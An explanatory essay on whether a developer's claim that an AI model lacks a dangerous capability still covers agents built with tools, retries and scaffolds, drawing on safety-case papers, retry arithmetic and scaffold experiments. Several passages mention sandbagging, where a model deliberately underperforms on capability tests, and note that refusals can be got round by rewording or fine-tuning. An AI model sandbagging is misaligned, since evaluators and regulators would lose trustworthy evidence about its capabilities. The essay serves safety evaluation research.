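# When tools and scaffolds reopen the claim that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

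## Inability claims and the agents built on a model

An inability claim is the claim that an AI model lacks the capability to cause a specified serious harm, such as a damaging cyberattack, even if someone tries to make it. Companies that train large AI models rely on such claims when they decide how much protection a new model needs before release. The evidence comes mostly from tests of dangerous skills, and it applies to the model tested. But models now do much of their demanding work inside agents, which combine a model with software that lets it run code, search the web, keep notes and try again after a failure. An agent can often do things that its model cannot do alone, so a claim that was true of the model may be false of the agent.

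In a hypothetical case, a company tests its language model on a set of cyber tasks, with one attempt at each and no tools, and the model solves 6% of them. The company had decided beforehand to treat the model's hacking ability as dangerous at a score of 20% or more, so it signs a statement that the model falls below the limit and publishes the statement with the model. A second company then connects the model to a shell (a program that executes typed commands on a computer), a search engine and a loop that sends the model back to work whenever an attempt fails. The model itself is unchanged, but nobody has rerun the test with these additions, so the second company's customers cannot tell from the signed statement whether the product they are using also falls below the limit.

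The model developer is the company that trained the model, and the agent builder is the company that assembled the product. One company can be both. OpenAI, for example, sells agents called Dots that run on its own model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about them to the model's system card, the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. Tools are functions outside the model that it can call, such as the shell and the search engine. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that prompts the model, runs its tool calls, keeps its memory and determines when to retry or stop.

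"Base model" here means the model on which someone builds an agent. Some researchers reserve the term for a model that has only been through pretraining, the first phase, in which it learns to predict text. The wider sense fits the problem better because agent builders usually start with a model that has had much further training, often including practice at calling tools.

### What the claim asserts

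In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) write that a developer who argues from inability claims its systems would lack the capability to do serious damage even if anyone could download them and every safeguard were removed. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) adds that the model must be unable to perform the dangerous action even if it were sufficiently motivated and nothing else prevented it.

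Clymer and colleagues also require that the inability hold "in any realistic deployment setting". A shell and a search engine are ordinary equipment for a model in 2026, so by this definition the hypothetical developer's claim covered agents from the start, although the developer tested none.

The 20% in the example is a capability limit, the level of performance above which a developer or regulator treats a capability as dangerous. Real limits are often stated in words rather than numbers. According to OpenAI's account of its preparations for releasing Astra (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level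 goal.

Nobody can safely or legally test a model on live critical systems, so testers use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks chosen because failing them is evidence that the model can't do the dangerous one. In an example from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), someone with technical training but little knowledge of security uses a model to attack critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model does not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. Ideally, the score that counts as failure is set by experiments in which people at each skill level try the same challenges.

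The hypothetical 20% could be the share of tasks that apprentices solved. Goemans and colleagues imagine that the people in such a comparison with a model can use internet search. If the hypothetical developer set up its comparison this way, its human subjects had a search engine and its model did not.

Other limits are numerical from the start. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* gives the example of 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. A limit that strict leaves little room for argument about what counts as failure, but the test result still depends on how hard the testers tried to make the model succeed.

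That effort is called elicitation. In the most demanding version Goemans and colleagues describe, testers give the model tools such as a web browser, build a scaffold around it, train it further on relevant examples, and refine all of this over several rounds until the improvements become small. They accept less elicitation when the attacker in the scenario is unskilled. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test elicited and what a better scaffold, prompt or further training could elicit. A score of 6% from one attempt without tools, which is very light elicitation, is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and an inability claim needs an upper bound.

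Developers can allow for the gap with a safety margin between the measured result and the limit, which is 14 percentage points in the example. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a margin based on time and training instead. It allows for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, plus a stated amount of extra training. The developer must prepare a new argument once either allowance runs out.

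### Where developers make such claims

System cards contain many inability claims. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), Anthropic determined that the model "does not cross the automated AI R&D capability threshold", the company's limit for the ability to automate AI research. It noted that Sonnet 5 was less capable than another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, on every automated evaluation.

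Inability claims can lapse as models improve. OpenAI had assessed its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" rather than "Critical" in cyber capability, in effect claiming that they could not do what the Critical level describes. In a later statement (2026), OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical capabilities, and GPT-6 Astra then became its first model at that level, so the cyber inability claim no longer holds for its strongest models. Developers still make inability claims about less capable models and other dangers, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 5.

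A safety case sets out the reasoning more fully. Buhl and colleagues describe it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where it will be used. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In 2024, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues observed in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments to show that their systems could not cause catastrophic harm.

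A safety case must state the conditions under which it holds, and for AI those conditions are hard to keep fixed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives "the model cannot perform X harmful capability" as an example of a claim. It also lists scaffolding, further training and the context of use among the things that change an AI system's risks.

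Inability claims can also accompany a model as it passes from company to company. An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a system's components, including its models, datasets and software. Voluntary guidelines from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) provide for these inventories to describe each model's capabilities and known limitations and to link to its model or system card. An inability claim can therefore appear in the description or in the linked card.

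A developer can also sign the claim, which makes it an attestation. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives the general form as "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", and lists a benchmark score as one example of a property. The signature lets the agent builder check who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since. Signing does not make a claim about a model apply to a new product built on it, and the Coalition leaves responsibility for the finished system with the company that integrates the model.

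Listing every part of the agent would not settle whether it lacks the dangerous capability either. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) tried to build a fuller inventory and concluded that it could record what a system contains but not how the ingredients interact to create vulnerabilities. In the hypothetical case, the inventory could correctly list the model, its 6% score, the shell and the search engine without showing what the model can do with those tools.

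### One run of an agent

Suppose the agent builder's product takes on one of the capture-the-flag tasks from the developer's test. The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing the task, a list of the available tools with instructions for calling them, and any notes from earlier work. The model responds with text that names a tool and the input to send to it, such as a shell command to list the files in a folder. This tool call is only text in an agreed format. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the command, adds the result to the prompt, whether a list of files or an error message, and calls the model again.

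After many such rounds, the accumulated text may exceed what the model can read at once. The scaffold then moves some of it into storage, or has the model write a summary, and selects what to show the model later. When the model proposes an answer, the scaffold checks it. Here it only tests whether the string matches, but for other tasks it may run a test program or ask a model to judge. If the answer is wrong, the scaffold begins another attempt, perhaps with a note on what went wrong. It stops when an answer passes or when the budget of time, money or attempts runs out.

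*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, *A* = ⟨*M*, *H*⟩, where *M* is the model (or several models) and *H* is the harness. It divides the harness into six components, which correspond roughly to the steps above.

| Step | Who performs it | Harness component in Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble the prompt | Scaffold | Context manager |
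| Choose and write the tool call | Model | None |
| Run the tool call | Scaffold | Action interface |
| Return the result | Scaffold | Observation interface |
| Keep and retrieve memory | Scaffold, sometimes with a summary by the model | State and artifact store |
| Check the answer | Scaffold, sometimes with a model as judge | Verification and governance layer |
| Retry or stop | Scaffold | Control loop |

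Every scaffold needs the model's knowledge and its judgement about what to try next. But the developer's test left out nearly everything else in the table. If the model wrote a sensible first command, nothing ran it, so the model never saw the output that might have led to a second.

Retries can raise a model's success rate even without tools. Suppose the hypothetical model has the same 6% chance of solving each task and its attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then 1 − 0.94^*k*, which is 11.6% for two attempts, 16.9% for three and 21.9% for four. With a reliable check, four attempts would take the model over the 20% limit. But if the model always solves the same 6 tasks in every 100 and never solves the others, retries add nothing. Both models score 6% on a single attempt, so the developer cannot distinguish them from that result. An agent could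 also exceed 21.9% after four attempts, since tools can raise the chance of success on each one and memory lets later attempts use information from earlier ones.

The split of work between model and scaffold also changes over time. Guo and colleagues describe a move towards training models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors themselves. Testing such a model without tools may not exercise some of the skills it was trained to have.

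### Inability, refusal and restriction

A model may fail to produce a harmful result because it cannot, because something prevents it, or because it will not. Goemans and colleagues similarly distinguish three kinds of argument: inability arguments must hold "even absent any safeguards", control arguments rely on the safeguards in place, and trustworthiness arguments rely on a capable model behaving well anyway.

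Refusals are evidence about a model's trustworthiness, not its inability. A model that declines to write an attack program may still know how to write one, and a user who rewords the request or trains the model further may get the program. Restrictions on what a model can be used for are a form of control. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) covers a single model in two configurations, and safeguards in Fable block some cyber and biology tasks. Anthropic describes the pair as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released, and does not argue that the underlying model is weak at hacking. When a safeguard stops a Fable user, the failure is not evidence of what the model could do without the safeguard.

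The hypothetical attestation concerns only inability, but a raw score does not distinguish inability from refusal. A model that refuses 94 tasks in 100 and solves the other six also scores 6%. This is one reason Clymer and colleagues require the model to fail the proxy tasks even after developers have trained it specifically to do them. Such training can also help expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

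Missing tools create a similar confusion that is easier to overlook. Some of the hypothetical model's failures were real inability, because it could not work out the weakness in the practice system and a shell would not have helped. In other cases it found the right approach but had no means of carrying it out. Those failures came from a restriction in the test set-up rather than from any safeguard, and the agent builder removed that restriction by connecting the shell. The developer's 6% success rate does not show how many of the 94 failures in every hundred attempts were of each kind, and whether the agent stays under 20% depends largely on that split.

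## What must be true for an inability claim to cover an agent

Whether a model's test failures are evidence about an agent depends on the argument that connects the test to the danger. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues divide that argument into six premises. Tools or a scaffold can undermine five of them.

### The premises

The argument first requires a red team, a group of testers who act as attackers, to identify the ways in which users, or the AI system itself, could cause the harm if nothing restricted them. Tools can leave that list incomplete by opening routes that nobody would think of for a model alone. If the model has a shell, for example, testers must list what it might do there as well as the questions a criminal might ask in a chat window. Balesni and colleagues set a similar condition in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, asking developers to map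 all the capabilities that could lead to harm and how these depend on each other. They add that there is no agreed procedure for showing that such a map is complete.

The red team then designs proxy tasks, which must be chosen so that a system that fails them cannot carry out the strategies on the list. One example in *Safety Cases* is a set of questions about developing biological weapons, on which a dangerous system would get more than 50% right. A model that answers from memory and scores badly probably lacks the information, but an agent with a search engine might find it, so the model's failure doesn't imply that the agent would fail. This is less of a problem for another example, opening an account on a website with a browser, because the test already includes the tool.

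The model must fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which here means further training on worked examples of those tasks. No later scaffold can make this premise false, because the tests have already been run. But the argument also assumes that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever the model can do. An agent would disprove that assumption by succeeding in a way the worked examples never showed.

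The inability must also last for the whole period of the claim, even as the system learns or people modify it. A scaffold with memory lets an agent learn from weeks of use without any change to the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed). An agent builder could argue that connecting a shell modifies nothing because the weights stay the same, but the agent may still learn. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make a related point in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task looks safe, but it might pick up the missing skill from material in its prompt.

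The remaining premise is that the red team is about as good as users and AI systems at finding harmful strategies. Clymer and colleagues say scaffolds make this premise difficult to support, because they expect red teams to miss the best scaffold for any given task. A developer can argue that better scaffolds will add too little to matter, or can monitor scaffolds as they improve and repeat the assessment. Monitoring helps only while the developer can still withdraw the model, which is impossible once the weights are public or stolen.

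The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues has more steps before the test. The developer lists risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target, and examines the easiest ones, assuming that an AI model that cannot manage those cannot manage harder ones. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, decides which scores count as dangerous, picks one or more ways of running the test and reports the results. Tools can make the assumption about difficulty false, because a specialised program may help an agent complete a task that people find hard but not one that they find easy.

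The template addresses agents at the step where the developer chooses how to run the test. An attacker with technical skills could build an agent from the model, and Goemans and colleagues think this agent might achieve more than the attacker would in a chat window. They therefore want the agent tested separately, which the hypothetical developer did not do. The template also includes a claim that testers drew out the model's capabilities as fully as the risk model requires. Careful testing cannot fully establish this claim, because some people who discover better scaffolds have reasons to keep them secret.

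### What a success proves and what a failure proves

According to Barnett and Thiergart, evaluations can establish a lower bound on what an AI system can do but not an upper bound. One reason is that a single successful harness is enough to show that a model can power a dangerous agent, while showing that it cannot would require ruling out every possible harness, and nobody can list them all. If a developer tries ten harnesses and all of them fail, another might still succeed.

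The success must be genuine. An agent that found the answer in its training data, or got a wrong answer past a faulty checker, has not demonstrated the capability. The claim also depends on how often an agent must succeed to count as capable. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". One success in a thousand attempts would not meet that standard, but it could be enough for an attacker who can easily make a thousand attempts. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) separates average performance from best-case performance, which is what an agent can do when it has the resources to work around incidental failures. Inability claims concern best-case performance, whereas the hypothetical 6% is an average.

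Failures are still evidence of inability, but a developer who has tried a shell, a search engine, fine-tuning and hundreds of retries has a much stronger case than one who tried a single prompt. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model if they were better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. The developer would then be claiming only that these attackers could not build a successful *H*, which testing can support. If the weights are public, though, attackers are on nearly the same footing as the evaluators.

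### Three claims that one attestation could make

The hypothetical attestation says that the model "falls below the limit", and a reader could take this in three ways.

Read narrowly, the inability claim is only that the model solved 6% of the tasks with one attempt per task and no tools. Nothing an agent builder does can make that false. But the agent is a different configuration from the one tested, so the claim gives the builder's customers no assurance about it.

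A broader reading covers every scaffold that someone could plausibly build. Clymer and colleagues define an inability claim this broadly, and Lee and colleagues give a still broader example, in which a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Building an agent tests the broad claim. If the agent scores 30%, the result shows that the claim was already false when the developer signed it. If the agent scores 15%, the result doesn't refute the claim, though someone else may build a better agent next month.

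The attestation could also mean that the model scored 6% as tested and that no plausible agent would add the 14 points needed to reach the limit. Under this reading, each addition to the agent uses up part of the safety margin. The builder can't tell how much is left without measuring the agent or estimating the gain from evidence about earlier scaffolds. The 6% score can't justify the margin because it doesn't measure what tools or retries would add.

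As test results approach the limit, "our confidence in this inability argument should decrease", according to *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the cyber template that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote with the Centre for the Governance of AI. AISI would become less sure that the tests represent the real danger, that the limit is in the right place and that the model is not sandbagging. For more capable systems, it expects developers to need additional arguments, for example about safeguards against misuse. If the agent builder reran the test and got 17%, the result would still be a pass, but it would be much weaker evidence of inability than 6% from an equally thorough test.

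### Repeated attempts

If a model solves each task with probability *p* per attempt, the earlier retry calculation puts its chance of solving a task within *k* attempts at 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This assumes the attempts are independent and the checker is never wrong. At *p* = 0.06, the chance of success within ten attempts is 46%, more than twice the hypothetical limit.

Many other cases with the same 6% average fall between this one and a model that always solves the same few tasks. The table adds two of them.

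| How the 6% average arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 6% chance | 6% | 46% | 99.8% |
| Half the tasks have a 12% chance, the rest none | 6% | 36% | 50% |
| 15% of tasks have a 40% chance, the rest none | 6% | 15% | 15% |
| 6% of tasks always succeed, the rest never | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The attested average is consistent with all four rows. Retries alone take the agent past 20% in two of them, but no number of retries would do so in the other two.

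More tasks would not help the developer tell the rows apart. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that *n* attempts per task reveal only *n* moments of the distribution of success rates, where the first moment is the average and later ones describe its spread and shape. A test with one attempt per task reveals the average and nothing else, however many tasks it includes. They also derive an inequality that shows what can still be said. If *R*(*n*) is the share of tasks that remain unsolved after *n* attempts, then for any larger number *k*,

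*R*(*n*)^(*k*/*n*) ≤ *R*(*k*) ≤ *R*(*n*).

For the hypothetical model, *R*(1) is 0.94, so *R*(10) lies between 0.94^10, or about 0.54, and 0.94. The model's chance of success within ten attempts is therefore between 6% (the bottom row of the table) and 46% (the top row).

The developer could measure how often the model succeeds within ten attempts by making ten attempts at each task, but its success rate with more attempts would remain uncertain. Singh and Singh used public records of 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics and programming problems to work out what a test with only 16 attempts could have shown. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest possible failure rate after 1,000 attempts ranged from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest.

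Real models tend to fall between the extremes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that whenever success rates vary between problems, the formula that assumes equal difficulty gives only an upper bound on the share solved.

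The bound applies to fresh attempts with the same chance of success each time, so an agent that learns from its earlier attempts can exceed it. Too small a token budget per attempt can also make an agent look incapable. AISI found that around 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only when the agent could use 10 million tokens (word fragments) or more.

The formula's other assumption is that the checker is perfect. Capture-the-flag tasks come close to meeting it, since a submitted string either matches the flag or does not. Proof checkers also come close. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) class them as oracles in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* because they never accept a wrong answer. Program tests and AI judges sometimes accept wrong answers, and the scaffold may then stop and submit one.

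Iyengar gives an exact formula for this case. Let τ be the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer and *f* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Then *a* = τ*p* is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*) is the chance that the checker accepts it at all. The probability of submitting a correct answer after up to *k* attempts is

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*).

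Suppose the hypothetical checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the agent has a 6% chance of solving each task in one attempt, ten attempts succeed 38% of the time instead of 46%, and more attempts can never raise its success rate above *a*/*s*, which is 56%. Stroebl and colleagues found that, on two sets of programming tasks, weaker models got more wrong answers past the checker. Even with unlimited retries, some of those models could not match one attempt by a stronger model.

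Adding checkers has limited benefit because they miss some of the same errors. On one mathematics test in Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers were accepted as correct by at least six of eight AI judges.

An imperfect checker therefore limits many agents, but a developer should be careful about relying on that limit in a safety argument. An attacker can sometimes use the target as the checker, since an attempted break-in either works or fails. The consequences of failing then limit retries. If a failed attempt raises an alarm, the attacker may not get ten attempts.

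### Tasks with many steps

Most serious harms would take many steps, and an error at any step can make the whole attempt fail. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a ten-step task about 11% of the time.

If a scaffold detects a failed step and allows one retry, the step fails only if both attempts do. The model still succeeds on 80% of individual attempts, but the success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.2², or 96%, and the ten-step task succeeds about 66% of the time. With two retries per step, it succeeds 92% of the time. A single retry per step also increases the longest task that the agent completes at least half the time from three steps to sixteen.

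These figures assume that the scaffold detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the success rate per step is 88% and the ten-step task succeeds 28% of the time. The figures also assume that a retry has the same 80% chance of success as the first attempt. If the model fails because it does not understand the step, the retry will probably fail too, and in the extreme case the success rate for the whole task stays at 11%. Some steps cannot be retried, for instance because an error destroys the material or locks the account.

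Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether errors compound at a constant rate. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named a word at each turn and had the model add its number to a running total. Most of the models made almost no mistakes on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because earlier mistakes in the history made new ones more likely. When the researchers planted mistakes in the history, models made more mistakes later, and when they filled it with correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 was much higher. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models trained to reason at length before answering.

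For models that do show it, a scaffold could raise the success rate on later steps by removing failed steps from the prompt. The retry calculation leaves out this possible gain.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took error correction much further, without an outside checker. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs under fixed rules, which takes more than a million moves with 20 discs. Language models working alone failed once the puzzle had more than about six discs. The researchers gave each move to a separate model call, discarded responses that showed signs of confusion, and kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. Relatively small models were enough for the system to finish the 20-disc puzzle without an error.

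If all the wrong votes go to one rival answer, the correct answer wins such a vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, accepting an answer only once it leads by three votes raises the success rate per step to 98.5%, and ten steps in a row succeed 86% of the time. This method works only if somebody already knows how to divide the task into steps and the correct answer at each step is more likely than any wrong one. When the model is right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake, voting lowers its success rate on that step to 23%. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle meets both conditions unusually well. An attack on an unfamiliar computer system would often fail the first, since the attacker discovers the steps along the way.

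So the multi-step figures are best treated as illustrations of how large the effect could be. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls independent compounding of errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The evidence it reviews suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to go completely wrong, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. A developer who tested single steps and multiplied their success rates could therefore overestimate or underestimate the agent's chance of completing the whole task.

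### Tools that supply what the model lacks

Retries don't help a model that has no chance of completing a task, because 1 − (1 − 0)^*k* is zero for every *k*, but tools can change *p*, the model's chance of success on each attempt.

How much a tool helps depends on what the model lacks. Suppose a task requires a sensible plan and one specialised fact. The model produces a good plan 60% of the time and recalls the fact 10% of the time, and the two are independent, so it succeeds 6% of the time. A search engine that raises the chance of having the fact to 90% raises success on a single attempt to 54%, which is more than the 46% chance of at least one success that ten attempts without tools could give. If the task instead requires a long calculation that the model always gets wrong, a code interpreter may make success likely. A model that rarely forms a sensible plan gains little from a search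 engine, and it may also fail to recognise the fact when the search returns it.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their combination is unsafe. In the hypothetical case, neither the model nor the search engine is dangerous by itself, so separate certificates for the two would both be correct. The proof shows that such combinations are possible, but not that they are common, so testing is needed to determine whether a particular model and tool form one.

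People disagree somewhat about how to describe what tools do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the word "affordances" for resources such as internet access and the ability to run code. It treats a system's capabilities as having an absolute limit, and affordances as partly determining how close the system comes to it. On that view, a test without tools measures some point below the limit. One could equally say that the agent is a new system with a higher limit. If the agent turns out to be dangerous, the wording affects whether the developer seems at fault for testing too lightly or the builder for adding a capability, but the agent needs a test under either description.

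Balesni and colleagues doubt that a developer can limit its claim to uses without tools for long. As AI systems become more autonomous, they may obtain affordances that their deployers never intended to provide, which makes it difficult to argue that a system is harmless because it lacks those affordances.

### Whether fine-tuning already covers scaffolds

A developer could reply that scaffolds are a minor worry if its testers fine-tuned the model on the proxy tasks. Training changes the model, whereas a scaffold only controls the model's inputs and what happens to its outputs. If the model still fails after training, it may have no hidden ability for a scaffold to bring out.

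Many agent builders can only use a model through its developer's servers and cannot retrain it freely, so testers who fine-tune the model give it a kind of help that those builders' agents will lack. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals and make sandbagging harder, which a scaffold may not do.

But a fine-tuned model's score with one attempt per task is not an upper bound on its score with ten. Suppose training doubles the hypothetical model's score from 6% to 12%, still well under the limit. If all the tasks are equally hard, the original model reaches 46% with ten attempts and the trained one 72%.

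Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, published by Redwood Research, separates two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates how far a human adversary could take a model by scaffolding it or training it further. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates how much better the model might perform in real use than in the test, for example because it sandbagged the test. Clymer discusses fine-tuning on the dangerous task mainly as a method for generalization-bounding. Scaffolds that people build fall under human-bounding, so a developer who relies on fine-tuning to rule out gains from scaffolds may be estimating the wrong quantity.

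For human adversaries, Clymer proposes comparing the red team's labour and skill with the attackers'. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and its members are probably more skilled. The red team can also use any better scaffolds that outsiders publish. This is a sensible way to bound what a lone attacker could build, but it works less well for an attacker who rents a commercial agent. That attacker starts with a scaffold that a company's engineers may have spent years improving and may never have published. The red team would need access to that product, or to something as good.

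Clymer also restricts the comparison to a stationary deployment, where the model and its surroundings stay fixed. A developer probably cannot stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", so the essay recommends repeating the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods advance, while the software remains secure on the developer's servers. Connecting a new tool also changes the surroundings, so by Clymer's reasoning the earlier result does not automatically carry over to the new agent.

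Even when the agent is fixed, fine-tuning can miss its best strategy. Training on human demonstrations teaches a model to work as people do, but agents often do better by working differently. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that could solve hard physics problems either by deriving exact solutions or by writing a simulation. Fine-tuning it only on derivations would make it less likely to try a simulation, even if it is much better at simulations. Testers without a code interpreter would have had little reason to include simulations in the fine-tuning examples, so fine-tuning could lower the measured capability of the agent that the claim is supposed to cover.

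Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success instead of showing it how to succeed, so it can find strategies that people would not demonstrate. But it has to discover them during training, and there may be too many possible strategies to search. Developers can test their elicitation methods on models deliberately trained to underperform, to see whether the methods recover the hidden ability. Clymer points out that this test can only confirm the recovery of performance that somebody has already observed. It gives no direct evidence about what a model could do with a scaffold that nobody has built.

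Redwood Research treats the effectiveness of elicitation as "a messy empirical question". Fine-tuning best supports a claim that an agent lacks a capability when testers fine-tune the model inside an agent like the one being sold, give it the same tools and at least as many attempts, and repeat the work when the agent changes.

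## Controlled comparisons on general tasks

Researchers can measure how much a scaffold adds by keeping the model and the tasks fixed and changing only the software around the model. Most of these experiments use harmless work, such as looking up facts or repairing software, so they are indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities. A new scaffold makes almost no difference in some experiments and more than doubles the score in others.

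### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on questions requiring web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next level three times in each scaffold. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting the data.

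The baseline scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning about the next step and calling a tool. In planner-actor-rater, the same model writes a plan, carries it out with tools, then reviews the answer and either accepts it or asks for more work. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without tools, and the scaffold gives that plan to the same model in a fresh prompt.

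Claude Opus 4.7 showed the largest gap. On the harder questions, it answered 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, a difference of 28 points. But a software fault interrupted some runs, and the 28-point figure excludes them. Counting them as failures lowers the planner-actor-rater score to 70% and the gap to 14 points.

The fault interrupted 314 runs, all with Anthropic models in the two planning scaffolds. The 28-point figure would be right if those runs would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest. That is doubtful, because the fault arose after the software dropped earlier web addresses from the model's context. This happens in long runs, which are probably more common on hard questions. The true gap probably lies between the two figures.

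The tools also differed, because the ReAct runs used a web browser while the two planning scaffolds shared a search tool and a text editor that ReAct lacked. A fair test of how a scaffold organises the work therefore has to compare the two planning scaffolds with each other. The table gives percentage-point differences in accuracy on the harder questions.

| Model | Best minus worst of three scaffolds, all runs | The same, without interrupted runs | Between the two planning scaffolds, all runs | The same, without interrupted runs |
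|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.7 | 22.1 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.0 | 27.9 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7 | 16.7 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, and their scores for Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 were within about 4 points of each other, a difference that could be due to chance. The large gap for Opus is between ReAct and both planning scaffolds, so the planning stage, the tools or both could explain it. The organisation of the work did matter for Gemini, which scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor, and for Haiku, which scored at least 20 points higher with planner-actor-rater.

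Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. With interrupted runs excluded, the gap between scaffolds on the easier questions fit that prediction, at 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest of the three. But Opus got over 80% of these questions right in every scaffold, which left little room for a better scaffold to raise its score. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, in the same order, though GPT-5.5, another leading model, had the smallest gap. Because the results are mixed, a developer can't assume that scaffolds will matter less for its next model.

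Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to limit costs. Writing a plan may partly replace that reasoning, so the planning scaffolds might add less when extended reasoning is on.

### Well-made scaffolds against each other

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, got a different result in February 2026. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent completes half the time. METR usually runs models in one of two general scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Sceptics had suspected that results from these scaffolds understate what models can do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into their own coding products, Claude Code and Codex.

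METR therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. To see whether any difference could be due to chance, it randomly resampled the results many times and compared the time horizons in each bootstrap sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what we would expect if the two scaffolds worked equally well. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. If anything, METR's own Triframe was better for GPT-5, though the difference was not statistically significant.

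Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon, so a shortage of tokens does not seem to explain its result. The products' intended use may explain some of the result. People mostly use them interactively and check the work as it proceeds, but METR's tasks had no human user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, as if a user were present.

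METR also had preliminary evidence that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe. Each commercial product was therefore compared with the general scaffold that suited its model. The comparison suggests that a company's extra engineering adds little to a scaffold that already works well, but it doesn't show that every scaffold is good enough.

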